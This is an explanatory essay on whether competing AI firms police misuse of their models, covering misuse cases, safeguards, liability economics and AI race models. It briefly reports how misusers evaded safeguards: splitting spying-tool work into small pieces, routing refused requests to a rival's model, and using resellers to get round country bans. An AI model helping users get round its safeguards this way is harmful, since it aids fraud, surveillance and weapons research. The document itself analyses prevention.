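# Do Competing AI Firms Police the Misuse of Their Technology?

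## What third-party misuse is and how a firm can police it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sell access to general-purpose AI models, which write text and computer code and can carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Most customers use them for ordinary work, but some use them to defraud people, break into computers, make sexual images of people without their consent, or do research that could lead to a weapon. A company can make such misuse harder, but doing so costs money and sometimes drives away customers, while most of the people it protects will never be customers. Whether firms that compete hard with one another will still make that effort is a question for both economics and AI safety.

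### What counts as misuse

Third-party misuse is the harmful use of a firm's AI system by someone other than the firm. The misuser may be a customer, a user of the customer's product, or a thief with a stolen password. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts AI harms by which party, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, a person deliberately instructs the system to do harm, against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system knowingly does something its developer did not intend, such as giving its human overseers a convincing answer that it knows to be wrong. In a mistake, no party has bad intent. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line that it doesn't know needs maintenance, causing a blackout.

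The remedies for misuse and misalignment differ and can conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning a model with human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think techniques without this side effect are possible in principle. A model that faithfully follows instructions will also follow a criminal's. A firm's spending on alignment is therefore poor evidence of how hard it works to prevent misuse.

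Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an account of people the company caught misusing its Claude models, describes a case of fraud. A studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as many of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these invented personas talked with at least 25,000 individuals, who paid for more messages after using up a quota. The victims dealt with the studio and had no reason to know that Anthropic was involved.

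The cyberattacks in the same account include thefts by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identifiers and millions of payment-card records, and posted it on a public website to pressure the company into paying a ransom. The theft harmed the company and everyone whose records were in the files. One attacker also used a stolen access key to run Claude on a victim's account for about three weeks.

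Making sexual images of someone without their consent takes much less skill. A person can have an image model produce a nude version of an ordinary photograph of a classmate or former partner. The victim is the person pictured, who has no contract with anyone involved. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists such images among the well-documented criminal uses of AI, along with scams and blackmail, but adds that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain scarce.

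Help with a biological weapon is harder to identify. In May 2026 someone asked Claude to help write a grant application for experiments on the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain that can last for months. The experiments, which a military research institute was to carry out, aimed to alter how the virus spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic's filters blocked the request. The company does not assert that the scientists meant harm, because similar research can lead to vaccines, and its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said it did not know whether anyone meant to weaponise the result, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The case has no known victim, but if such a virus had escaped or someone had released it, the victims would have been the people who caught it.

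Apart from the imagery, these cases all come from Anthropic's account of the misuse it caught, and it chose them as the most notable and novel. They show what misuse can look like but are little evidence of how often it happens. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic also had to act without knowing what the user intended, which is a common difficulty in policing misuse.

### The means of policing

Policing is everything a firm does to prevent, detect or punish third-party misuse. For the gravest dangers, it starts before any customer uses the model. According to Shah and colleagues, Google DeepMind tests whether a model is capable of severe harm and adds special safeguards only if it is. Severe harm here means significant harm to humanity. Dating fraud is far less serious, so a firm has to deal with it by more ordinary means.

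A firm can first vet customers at sign-up, by asking who they are, where they are and what they want the system for. Anthropic refuses to serve some countries, but misusers have repeatedly got round the rule with resellers, throwaway identities and rented servers in the United States. Stricter checks would take more staff and delay honest customers, some of whom would go to a supplier with looser checks.

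Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, which can stop a misuser who already has access. These refusals add little to the cost of running the system, but false refusals, which block legitimate requests, annoy customers. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian operator building tools to spy on people in Iran, but Anthropic found its safeguards less consistent when the operator split the work into small pieces. Removing the dangerous knowledge from the model altogether would be better still, but as of 2025, Shah and colleagues considered this technically hard to achieve and thought it might damage useful abilities too much to be practical.

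A firm can add a misuse classifier, a separate model that reads requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Because it reads everyone's traffic, the firm pays to process many harmless exchanges to catch a few bad ones, and the classifier adds its own false refusals. Such a classifier stopped the chikungunya application. Classifiers also kept a researcher who was planning bird flu experiments away from Anthropic's stronger models, and the researcher got mostly clerical help from its weakest ones. Two projects on toxins went through largely unhindered, by design. Their compounds could become medicines or poisons, and Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot allow the benefit while preventing the harm when nobody can reliably identify the user's intent.

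Some misuse can't be detected from a single conversation. Each conversation on the dating apps read like ordinary role-play, and the deception lay in the business around it. Firms therefore also monitor accounts over time. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company does this. Detection tools, staff or outside partners flag some activity, and investigators review it to understand what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, identify who is behind it. This requires skilled people, and it reduces customers' privacy because a firm can only investigate conversations it has kept. The platform behind the chikungunya request hid its content by using a service that retains no data, but honest businesses with trade secrets or medical records also have reasons to want such a service.

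The usual punishment is a ban, but firms can also use milder ones. OpenAI planned to let ChatGPT end chats in which someone appears fixated on violence, and to pause accounts after several chats are ended this way, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). When a firm bans a customer, it loses their fees and needs staff time to handle errors, and a determined misuser can easily evade the ban. After Anthropic banned the accounts linked to the chikungunya request, the operator was back within days.

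A report to the police goes further than closing an account because it can stop the person too. OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline to compare them with, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). Police reports also involve the plainest loss of privacy. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Florida woman whom deputies arrested at home after Anthropic reported a chat in which she allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Few people would object to that report, but users with nothing to hide may still write less freely after reading about it.

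A firm can limit access to its riskiest capabilities to vetted customers. After the toxin cases, Anthropic judged that restricted access was the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities. It already keeps two models, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, from the general public. Anthropic has seen no attempt to copy either model by training another on its answers, but it accuses seven Chinese laboratories of copying generally available models this way. Restricting access loses the firm sales and requires staff to vet applicants, and legitimate researchers have to wait.

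As a last resort, a firm can withhold a model entirely, or withhold its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, and the developer has no account to watch or ban. For example, a consultant used Claude to design a surveillance system in Mali that monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic's ban on the consultant did not affect the finished system, because it runs on local models at the client's own site. A firm that keeps its weights must also guard them against theft, and Shah and colleagues recommend limiting how many people can access them on their own.

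A firm that holds back a finished model has already paid for it but earns nothing from it while rivals sell theirs. It can also delay earlier, by putting off training. Lotz (2026) reported in November, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, that Anthropic had done this.

### Externalities and collective action

On a street with five bars, each bar earns more if it keeps serving people who are already drunk, and those people then shout under the neighbours' windows and drive home. The neighbours' lost sleep is an externality, which is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people outside the transaction. It does not appear in any bar's accounts, so a landlord who looks only at the accounts will serve too many drinks. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applies the same reasoning to AI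 and argues that firms will spend too little on preventing harm to people who are not their customers, unless lost sales, lawsuits or regulation make the firms bear the cost.

Now suppose the town council, tired of complaints, threatens to close the whole street at eleven. The five landlords would all be better off if they all stopped serving drunks. But a landlord who stops alone loses customers to the bar next door, and the street stays as loud as before. This is a collective-action problem, in which all would gain if all held back, but each loses by holding back alone. An older definition requires that each party does better by not holding back, whatever the others do. Askell and colleagues require only that each does better by not holding back given what it expects the others to do. Their weaker definition allows for a solution, because a landlord who expects the other four to stop may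 do better by stopping too.

A misuser blocked by one AI firm can move to another supplier, like the drinker who walks next door. This is called displacement. The developers of the platform behind the chikungunya request regarded academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to Claude's blocks, and they built a fallback that sent whatever Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) likewise reports that misusers may turn to different AI models at different points in their work.

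Commercial success gives a firm reasons both to police misuse and to tolerate it. A firm with a valuable business has more to lose from a scandal, which can drive away customers and bring in regulators, but each blocked request and each week of delay also costs it more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and make risks such as misuse more acute. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he described a "Race to the Top". He wrote that recruits who choose Anthropic for some responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers sometimes have a similar effect, he wrote, and Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Amodei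 is describing his own company, and he gives no measure of how strong the "Race to the Top" effect is.

The pressure to cut back on safety depends on how much a firm gains by being first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that this gain may be small, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and often do better in the end. They also note that drug companies rush to market without a general collapse in safety, most plausibly because regulation, liability and market forces already make them pay for much of the harm their products cause.

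### Three separate questions

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), so at least one firm does some policing. But Anthropic also bans people for using Claude from unsupported countries, so some of these bans may not have been for misuse. The total also doesn't measure how much misuse went undetected, so outside tests are needed alongside enforcement records.

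A firm may police misuse a good deal and still do less than it would without rivals, or more. Finding out whether competition raises or lowers the effort requires comparing stronger and weaker competition with other things roughly equal, and a young industry with few firms offers almost no such comparisons. Older markets in which firms have to watch their customers' conduct offer better ones, though they are less like AI. It also matters whether one measures effort or harm, because one firm can work hard to stop misuse and leave the public little safer if the misusers move to other firms.

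Even if all the firms want a common standard, each can gain by letting the others carry the burden, so somebody has to check who complies and penalize breaches. The public also has reason to be wary of such agreements. As Askell and colleagues point out, a price war is also a collective-action problem for the firms, and customers benefit when the firms fail to cooperate. Rivals that agree on which customers to refuse could be keeping out criminals or merely sparing themselves competition, so the content of the standard matters as much as its enforcement.

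## Theory of one firm's incentives: who bears the cost of misuse

A firm without a single rival would still have to decide how much policing to pay for. If it cares only about profit, it adopts a safeguard when:

*share of the harm that the firm bears × harm that the safeguard prevents > cost of the safeguard + revenue lost to false refusals*

Harm here means expected harm, which is the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability. The firm's share is the part of that loss that reduces its own profit, through lawsuits, fines, departing customers or anything else. Lost revenue slightly overstates the cost of false refusals, because a firm that turns a customer away also saves the cost of serving them.

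In a hypothetical example, safeguards cost an AI firm $20 million a year and prevent $100 million of expected harm. The firm gains from them only if it bears more than 20 percent of that harm. If false refusals also lose the firm $20 million in sales, the total cost is $40 million and the threshold rises to 40 percent. A firm that bears 30 percent of the harm would therefore buy the safeguards if they lost it no sales, but not if they lost it $20 million. The public would still be better off with the safeguards in the second case, unless the wrongly refused customers lost more than $60 million, which is the harm prevented minus the firm's total cost. A more accurate classifier can therefore make safeguards profitable by reducing false refusals, without any change in the law.

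Firms can also buy safeguards piece by piece. Suppose the first $5 million pays for a simple classifier that prevents $60 million of harm, and the next $15 million pays for investigators who prevent another $40 million. Leaving false refusals aside, the classifier is worth buying if the firm bears more than about 8 percent of the harm, but the investigators are worth hiring only if it bears more than 37.5 percent. A firm that bears 25 percent would therefore buy only the classifier. It would ban many accounts and publish impressive totals, but it would not spend the further $15 million that would save the public $40 million of harm.

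Owners and managers may also care about harm to strangers even when it doesn't affect profits. The firm then behaves as if it bore a larger share of the harm than it does financially, though outsiders can't easily tell how much larger.

### What makes a firm bear the harm

Customers punish a firm most reliably for harm they suffer themselves. The customer whose Claude account an attacker hijacked, for example, could have taken its business elsewhere. A firm has much less to fear from its customers over bystander harm, which falls on people who neither buy nor sell the system. The people whose records ShinyHunters published had no subscription to cancel. Some customers will leave a firm after a scandal, out of disgust or because their own clients object. But customers rarely see the crimes a safeguard prevents, while they notice every time it wrongly refuses a request.

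Employees can pressure a firm over harm to bystanders because they can care about that harm even if it doesn't affect them. Amodei describes this kind of pressure in his account of recruits who prefer responsible companies. It is strongest when the firm badly needs people who could easily work elsewhere, and it depends on those people finding out what the firm does about misuse.

Investors mostly transmit pressure from others. If they expect a lawsuit or a ban, they will pay less for the firm's shares, but harm that never costs the firm anything doesn't lower its value. A few may refuse on principle to fund a careless company. Insurers likewise depend on the courts, since a liability policy covers only what the firm legally owes. They can still influence the firm by turning a rare, distant loss into a premium it must pay this year.

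Courts can hold an AI firm liable for harm to bystanders, because a victim can sue a company without having been its customer. But the victim must first find out that an AI system was involved and which firm's it was, and someone who loses money to a fraudulent email sees only the email. The victim must then persuade a court that the firm is responsible for something a criminal chose to do.

The threat of new laws also gives firms a reason to prevent harm to bystanders, since bystanders vote. It can work before anyone has proved a case, and it can cover small losses spread over so many people that no one would sue. But new laws usually bind a whole industry, so one firm's good behavior reduces the threat only a little.

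### Harm larger than the firm

Courts cannot make a firm pay more than it has. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an AI system has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of helping someone do $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. A firm worth $50 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is at most $50 million a year. However strict the law, the firm bears at most 5 percent of the expected harm, so it would reject the safeguards in the earlier example. Its share could be even smaller, because much of an AI firm's value lies in expected future profits, which such a disaster might destroy before any court ruled.

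A firm that can't pay the full damages it might owe is judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this affects the care people take. Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, L the loss, and y the assets of the person or firm that might cause it. Society does best when x + p(x)L is as small as possible, which means spending on care until another dollar saves only a dollar of expected loss. Someone who can lose only y, and is indifferent to risk, minimises x + p(x)y instead. Whenever y is smaller than L, they stop too early, and if y is small enough they take no care. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000.

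This shortfall arises under strict liability, where the injurer pays for any harm it causes. A negligence rule, under which the injurer pays only if it took too little care, can reduce it. Suppose $40 million a year of safeguards would halve the risk of the trillion-dollar disaster. Under strict liability, the safeguards would cut the $50 billion firm's expected damages by only $25 million, less than they cost, so the firm would not buy them. Under negligence, they would save the firm the full $50 million in expected damages, because a careful firm owes nothing. The firm would then buy them, reducing the expected harm to the public by $500 million.

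A negligence rule works only if courts can determine what proper care would have been, which is difficult while safeguards are changing quickly. The rule also does little to discourage the activity itself because, as Shavell notes, a careful injurer doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen. An AI firm with good safeguards would therefore have no financial reason to consider whether to release a dangerous model at all.

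Firms in this position also have little reason to insure themselves. At a fair price, $1 trillion of cover would cost the firm in the example $1 billion a year, and $950 million of that would cover damages the firm could never have paid. Lawmakers can make insurance compulsory or require a minimum level of assets. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) found that such rules can improve decisions about risky activities but may also shut out some parties merely because they have few assets. Compulsory insurance tends to increase care if insurers can observe how careful a firm is, but otherwise it tends to weaken the incentive to take care. An insurer could test a misuse classifier with a standard set of malicious requests, but would find it much harder to judge how diligently a firm's investigators look for fraud that resembles ordinary role-play.

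Most misuse does far less damage than this. A leading AI firm could afford to compensate the victims of a dating fraud, and it is protected mainly by how hard it is to prove that the firm was responsible. A small company may be judgment-proof even for ordinary misuse. For example, a start-up that sells an app for digitally undressing people in photographs might be unable to pay a few hundred victims.

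### Making rivals share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a frontier firm, meaning one that builds the most capable models, caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other frontier firms would have to cover the rest. Friedman modelled this on the state guaranty funds that step in when an American insurance company becomes insolvent. Each firm's share would depend on its estimated risk, calculated with a formula that might include its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

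With six firms worth $50 billion each, the pool would be $300 billion. The industry would then bear up to 30 percent of the trillion-dollar disaster, compared with 5 percent when the responsible firm pays alone. The responsible firm loses everything either way, so the plan gives it little extra reason to be careful. Any new pressure has to come from the other five, which could now go bankrupt because of a rival's mistake. Friedman expects them to share safety tools, agree on common practices and outside audits, and perhaps insure one another, with better terms for safer members. Many of the largest American law firms already insure one another in this way.

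Sharing the bill could also make firms careless, since others would pay for part of the damage. To limit this, Friedman suggests that rivals should pay nothing until the responsible firm has used up its own money. But he worries that bankruptcy could interrupt valuable safety work and leave the firm's staff and assets to less scrupulous owners. He therefore considers having rivals start paying at a lower threshold, such as a fixed sum, and treating their payments as loans that the responsible firm must repay. He also concedes that the plan depends on the underlying law, since rivals have little to fear if courts rarely hold AI firms liable.

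The formula is also weak because computing power, model size and revenue measure a firm's size more than its care. A firm that doubled its spending on misuse classifiers would owe the same share unless the formula also counted safeguards, and someone would then have to inspect them. It is also unclear how much influence the other firms would have. They could offer a careless rival cheaper insurance or better tools, but they couldn't make it accept either, and a foreign developer might not belong to the scheme at all.

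### Liability for the gatekeeper

Making an AI firm pay for a crime that one of its users committed needs justification. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they neither commit nor mainly profit from but might be able to prevent. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. If a fraud depends on an accountant's approval, the accountant can stop it by refusing to approve the false accounts, and the threat of liability gives the accountant a reason to check them closely.

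The argument is strongest when the law can't easily deter the wrongdoer. A fraud ring may be anonymous, abroad or broke, while the AI firm it uses has a known address and money. The argument is weaker when the wrongdoer can bypass the gatekeeper, for example by switching to another model.

Liability can also make a gatekeeper refuse too much. Suppose an answer to a certain kind of biology question earns an AI firm $1 and is worth another $10 to an honest customer, but does $1,000 of harm on average if the person asking is malicious. Answering does more good than harm overall as long as fewer than about 1.1 percent of the people asking are malicious. If the firm owes nothing for the harm, it will answer however many are malicious. If it must pay for all the harm, it will refuse once more than 0.1 percent are malicious, because it weighs the full $1,000 against its own $1 and ignores the customer's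 $10. Making it pay for a tenth of the harm would put the cut-off at 1 percent, close to the best level.

These figures are invented, but the problem exists whenever an intermediary pays for the harm and receives only a small part of the benefit. Online marketplaces and social networks face it too. The problem shrinks if customers pay close to what the service is worth to them, or if the firm can tell honest customers from malicious ones. Liability gives the firm a reason to check identities when an affordable check would separate the two groups. If no check would, as with the toxin projects, the firm can only refuse everyone or take the risk. Students and small laboratories would probably lose access first, because they bring in little revenue and cost as much to vet as a large company.

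### Two models of the AI supply chain

Many people use AI through a product that one company has built on another company's general-purpose model. A travel agency, for example, might pay an AI provider for a model and use it to build a chatbot for its customers. Both companies can make the chatbot safer, but each would prefer that the other pay for the safety work.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a provider and a specialist company that adapts the provider's model. The two companies first agree on how to split the revenue. The provider then sets the model's initial level of safety, and the specialist can raise it. Revenue rises in proportion to the final level of safety, while each company's cost rises with the square of the improvement it makes, so each extra bit of safety costs more than the last.

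With the model's simplest numbers and an equal split of revenue, the provider's profit is f/2 − g² and the specialist's is f/2 − (f − g)², where g is the safety level the provider reaches and f is the final level. With no regulation, each company adds 0.25 and the final level is 0.5. If a regulator then requires the specialist, but not the provider, to reach at least 0.49, the requirement is below the level the product already meets. But the provider can now do nothing and leave the specialist to reach 0.49 alone. The specialist goes along because it still makes a tiny profit and would get nothing if it left the market.

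| Rule | Provider's safety level | Final safety level | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Provider must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is slight, but a weaker rule can lower safety further. With the same equal split, the formulas show that any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and a minimum of 0.38 would reduce it by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some minimum on the specialist alone will lower safety whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. The range of harmful rules is wider when the provider's share is larger.

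Rules for both companies can make the product safer and both companies richer, as the last row of the table shows. The companies couldn't reach this outcome by promise alone, because once the provider had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75 than by going on to 1. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some firms ask for regulation.

The result depends on customers paying more for a safer product. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that might give its own users bad advice. But a safeguard that protects only bystanders may bring in no revenue, and in this model neither company would pay for one unless a rule required it. The model also assumes that companies fully obey any rule they accept.

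*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a model in which weak regulation doesn't backfire. The model has one provider and several specialist companies that compete with one another. The provider first decides how much data to collect for safety training, then bargains with each company over a fee. The companies then add safety training of their own and decide how much to sell. They face fines or lose reputation after accidents, such as a chatbot giving unqualified legal advice, but the provider loses nothing directly. More data always makes accidents rarer, though each addition helps less than the one before.

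The provider still has a reason to invest, because companies will pay more for a safer model. But it has to share the gain with them when they bargain, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry. Suppose the provider captures half of the gain through subscription fees, its customers do some safety training of their own, and doubling the benefit to them takes four times as much data. By Tsoy's formulas, the provider would then collect only about a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's total profit. The companies would all gain by paying for more data, but this doesn't happen when each bargains with the provider separately. Tsoy suggests that a subsidy to the provider, partly funded by a tax on the industry, might help.

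The companies that adapt the model generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. A company with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, so part of its gain is their loss. The companies may still invest too little for the public, because the industry's profit doesn't include the harm accidents do to other people. Stronger competition can also reduce total investment in the model, because it leaves the companies with less profit to protect.

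In this model, a minimum safety level for either the provider or the companies never lowers the total, although a very strict one could make the companies give up the technology or drive the provider from the market. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the agreement on revenue probably matters too. In the earlier model, the provider's share of revenue is fixed before it decides how much to invest, so it can leave the work to the specialist and keep its full share. In Tsoy's model, the two sides set the fee after the investment, and a provider that has done less can't charge as much. Whether a weak rule backfires may therefore depend on the contracts that AI companies sign.

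Tsoy also considers what happens if the law makes the provider liable. If the law only moves part of the existing liability from the companies to the provider, safety doesn't change, because the provider raises its fees to match. Adding new liability can increase investment, though it also makes the whole business less profitable. This reasoning assumes that everyone can pay damages. If a small company is judgment-proof and its provider is not, moving liability to the provider means the damages get paid.

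Tsoy counts refusing to help with misconduct as a kind of safety, so the model is somewhat relevant to misuse. But it excludes catastrophic risks, and it leaves out refusals of legitimate requests by assuming that more safety training never makes a system less useful. It therefore gives little guidance on biological weapons, where the harm could exceed the firm's value and safeguards also block honest scientists.

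### Developer-level or downstream prevention

The argument so far assumes that an AI firm can prevent much misuse if it has a reason to. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disputed this in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in 2024. They argue that a model usually lacks the information needed to tell whether a request is harmful. A fraudulent email asking someone to click a link can read exactly like a genuine one, and the danger is in the linked web page, which the model has no access to. A model that refused to write such emails would have to refuse to write ordinary ones too. Similarly, most questions that a would-be bioterrorist asks are about general biology.

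They conclude that the main defences should be where the attack arrives, such as email filters and lists of dangerous web addresses, which stop fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them. They make an exception for sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. For sexual images of adults, a model can't determine whether the person pictured consented, but they think refusing all nude images can be worth the drawbacks. They also accept that a developer can usefully monitor accounts over time.

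Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay by the same two writers, extends the argument to government limits on what AI firms may release. They argue that such limits can delay misuse only briefly, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They would rather help hospitals, schools and power companies find and fix weaknesses in their software, and make dangerous biological materials harder to obtain. These measures would also work against attackers who don't use AI.

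In *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe replied to the first essay. He agrees that some safeguards belong elsewhere but argues that others sometimes belong in the model, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* finds many of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticisms compelling, but also reports the view that some harmful outputs are cheapest to prevent during model development. Economists call the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the least-cost avoider. A developer may well be that party when one classifier can stop an attack that thousands of hospitals and schools would otherwise each have to defend against. Kapoor and Narayanan describe many of these institutions as badly defended and accept that restricting access might help in the short run.

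The argument about missing context has also weakened since 2024 for some kinds of misuse. A developer can see very little of a fraud when its model writes a single email, but it can see most of the crime when its AI agent breaks into a network, searches it and copies the files. Attackers can still hide their purpose by dividing the work, as the Iranian operator did with his spying tools. Developers therefore seem better placed to stop attacks that their own systems carry out from start to finish, while email providers and banks seem better placed to stop frauds in which AI only writes the messages.

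The least-cost avoider doesn't have to be the one who pays. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers should morally bear some of the costs of misuse, since developers profit from the beneficial uses, but they see no legal way to make developers do so. Without one, a firm that cares only about profit has no more reason to pay for a hospital's defences than for a classifier that protects the hospital.

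## Theory of competition: racing, displaced misusers and shared reputation

Competition can change how much a firm spends on policing misuse even if the law and the technology stay the same. A firm with rivals may skimp on safety to launch first. Any misuser it blocks can try another supplier, and a scandal at another supplier can damage its reputation. Researchers have studied racing in the most detail, using models of firms that rush to build a very powerful AI system. In most of these models, the danger is a flaw in the system rather than a criminal who uses it, so the results apply only partly to misuse.

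### Racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

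Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If a team lowers its safety, s, by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e. But with n equal teams, the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases the cut raises the risk of disaster by ε. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each settle at a safety of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. Halving the enmity, e, lowers the risk to zero with two teams and to 60 percent with five.

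The risk in this race rises from 50 percent to 67 percent if the two teams know their own capabilities, whether or not they also know each other's. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

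*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed and a disaster becomes more likely. Up to a critical market size, firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Beyond it, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Extra resources can make the race safer when there are few firms, but their effect on risk reverses at the same critical size.

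In the model, a firm also has a reason to hold back first. If it can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A rival that expects the firm to speed up again soon has no reason to slow down.

It is less clear how much one firm can achieve this way. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, works through an example with three laboratories. The level of danger in the example comes from a published scenario, not from data. When the laboratories race, they pass through the most dangerous stage of AI development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interest would stretch the stage to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 percent. But if only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, the others slow only part of the way,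 because each keeps the whole benefit of going faster and counts only its own share of the added danger. Much of the danger then remains. With a different kind of prize, the others might not slow at all.

Two firms can also restrain each other if they fear the disaster enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily. Once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety, both firms risk losing all future profits. They race if that risk is low and keep to the pace of safety research if it is high. At levels in between, either outcome can be stable.

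Firms gain from restraint only if racing is very risky. Suppose profits would grow by 30 percent a year if both firms raced and by 10 percent if both kept to the safe pace. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, racing would have to carry a risk of ruin of roughly 20 percent a year for the firms to gain from restraint. Secrecy makes restraint even harder, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

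*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, a higher risk of catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which firms deploy at an expected loss, rather than deterring them from racing, though well-designed liability can deter them. The winner takes almost the whole prize, so a firm that waits has little left to protect. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms earn money as long as no disaster happens, so each has something to lose. Whether danger restrains AI firms therefore depends partly on how much the runner-up earns.

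*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies the decision to release a finished system. Two firms can each release now or test for longer, and the first to release gains a larger share of the market. A firm bears only part of the harm if its system proves unsafe. Either firm may release too early, sometimes only because it expects the other to. But each may also wait for the other to go first so it can learn from what goes wrong. Waiting is more attractive when the two systems are likely to share weaknesses and private tests reveal little.

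### How far the race models apply to misuse

The racing models treat safety mainly as something that slows a firm down. Some policing does, such as testing a new model for dangerous capabilities and building its classifiers before release. Most other policing happens after launch. Investigators cost money, and bans and false refusals lose the firm customers, but they hardly delay its next model, so a firm could lead the race and still police its users well. Policing and development do share some resources, however, since chips running a misuse classifier can't train a new model at the same time.

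The size of the prize matters as much for preventing misuse as for other kinds of safety. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may have no finish line, so firms may race indefinitely to stay ahead. They note that in such a race, a firm with a big lead has less reason to trade safety for speed. Misuse also gives a firm more chances to correct itself than it has in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a single random draw decides the outcome. A firm that hosts its own AI model can tighten its safeguards the week after a fraud, but it loses that chance if it publishes the weights.

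The models are also too optimistic about misuse because, in them, the racers' only reason to be careful is that a disaster would hurt them. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a winner that didn't mind causing a disaster would choose no safety at all. Most misuse harms bystanders and leaves the firm's business intact. Dating fraud creates far less than a 20 percent annual risk of ruin, so a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model would ignore it. An engineered pandemic that led governments to shut the industry down might come closer to that level.

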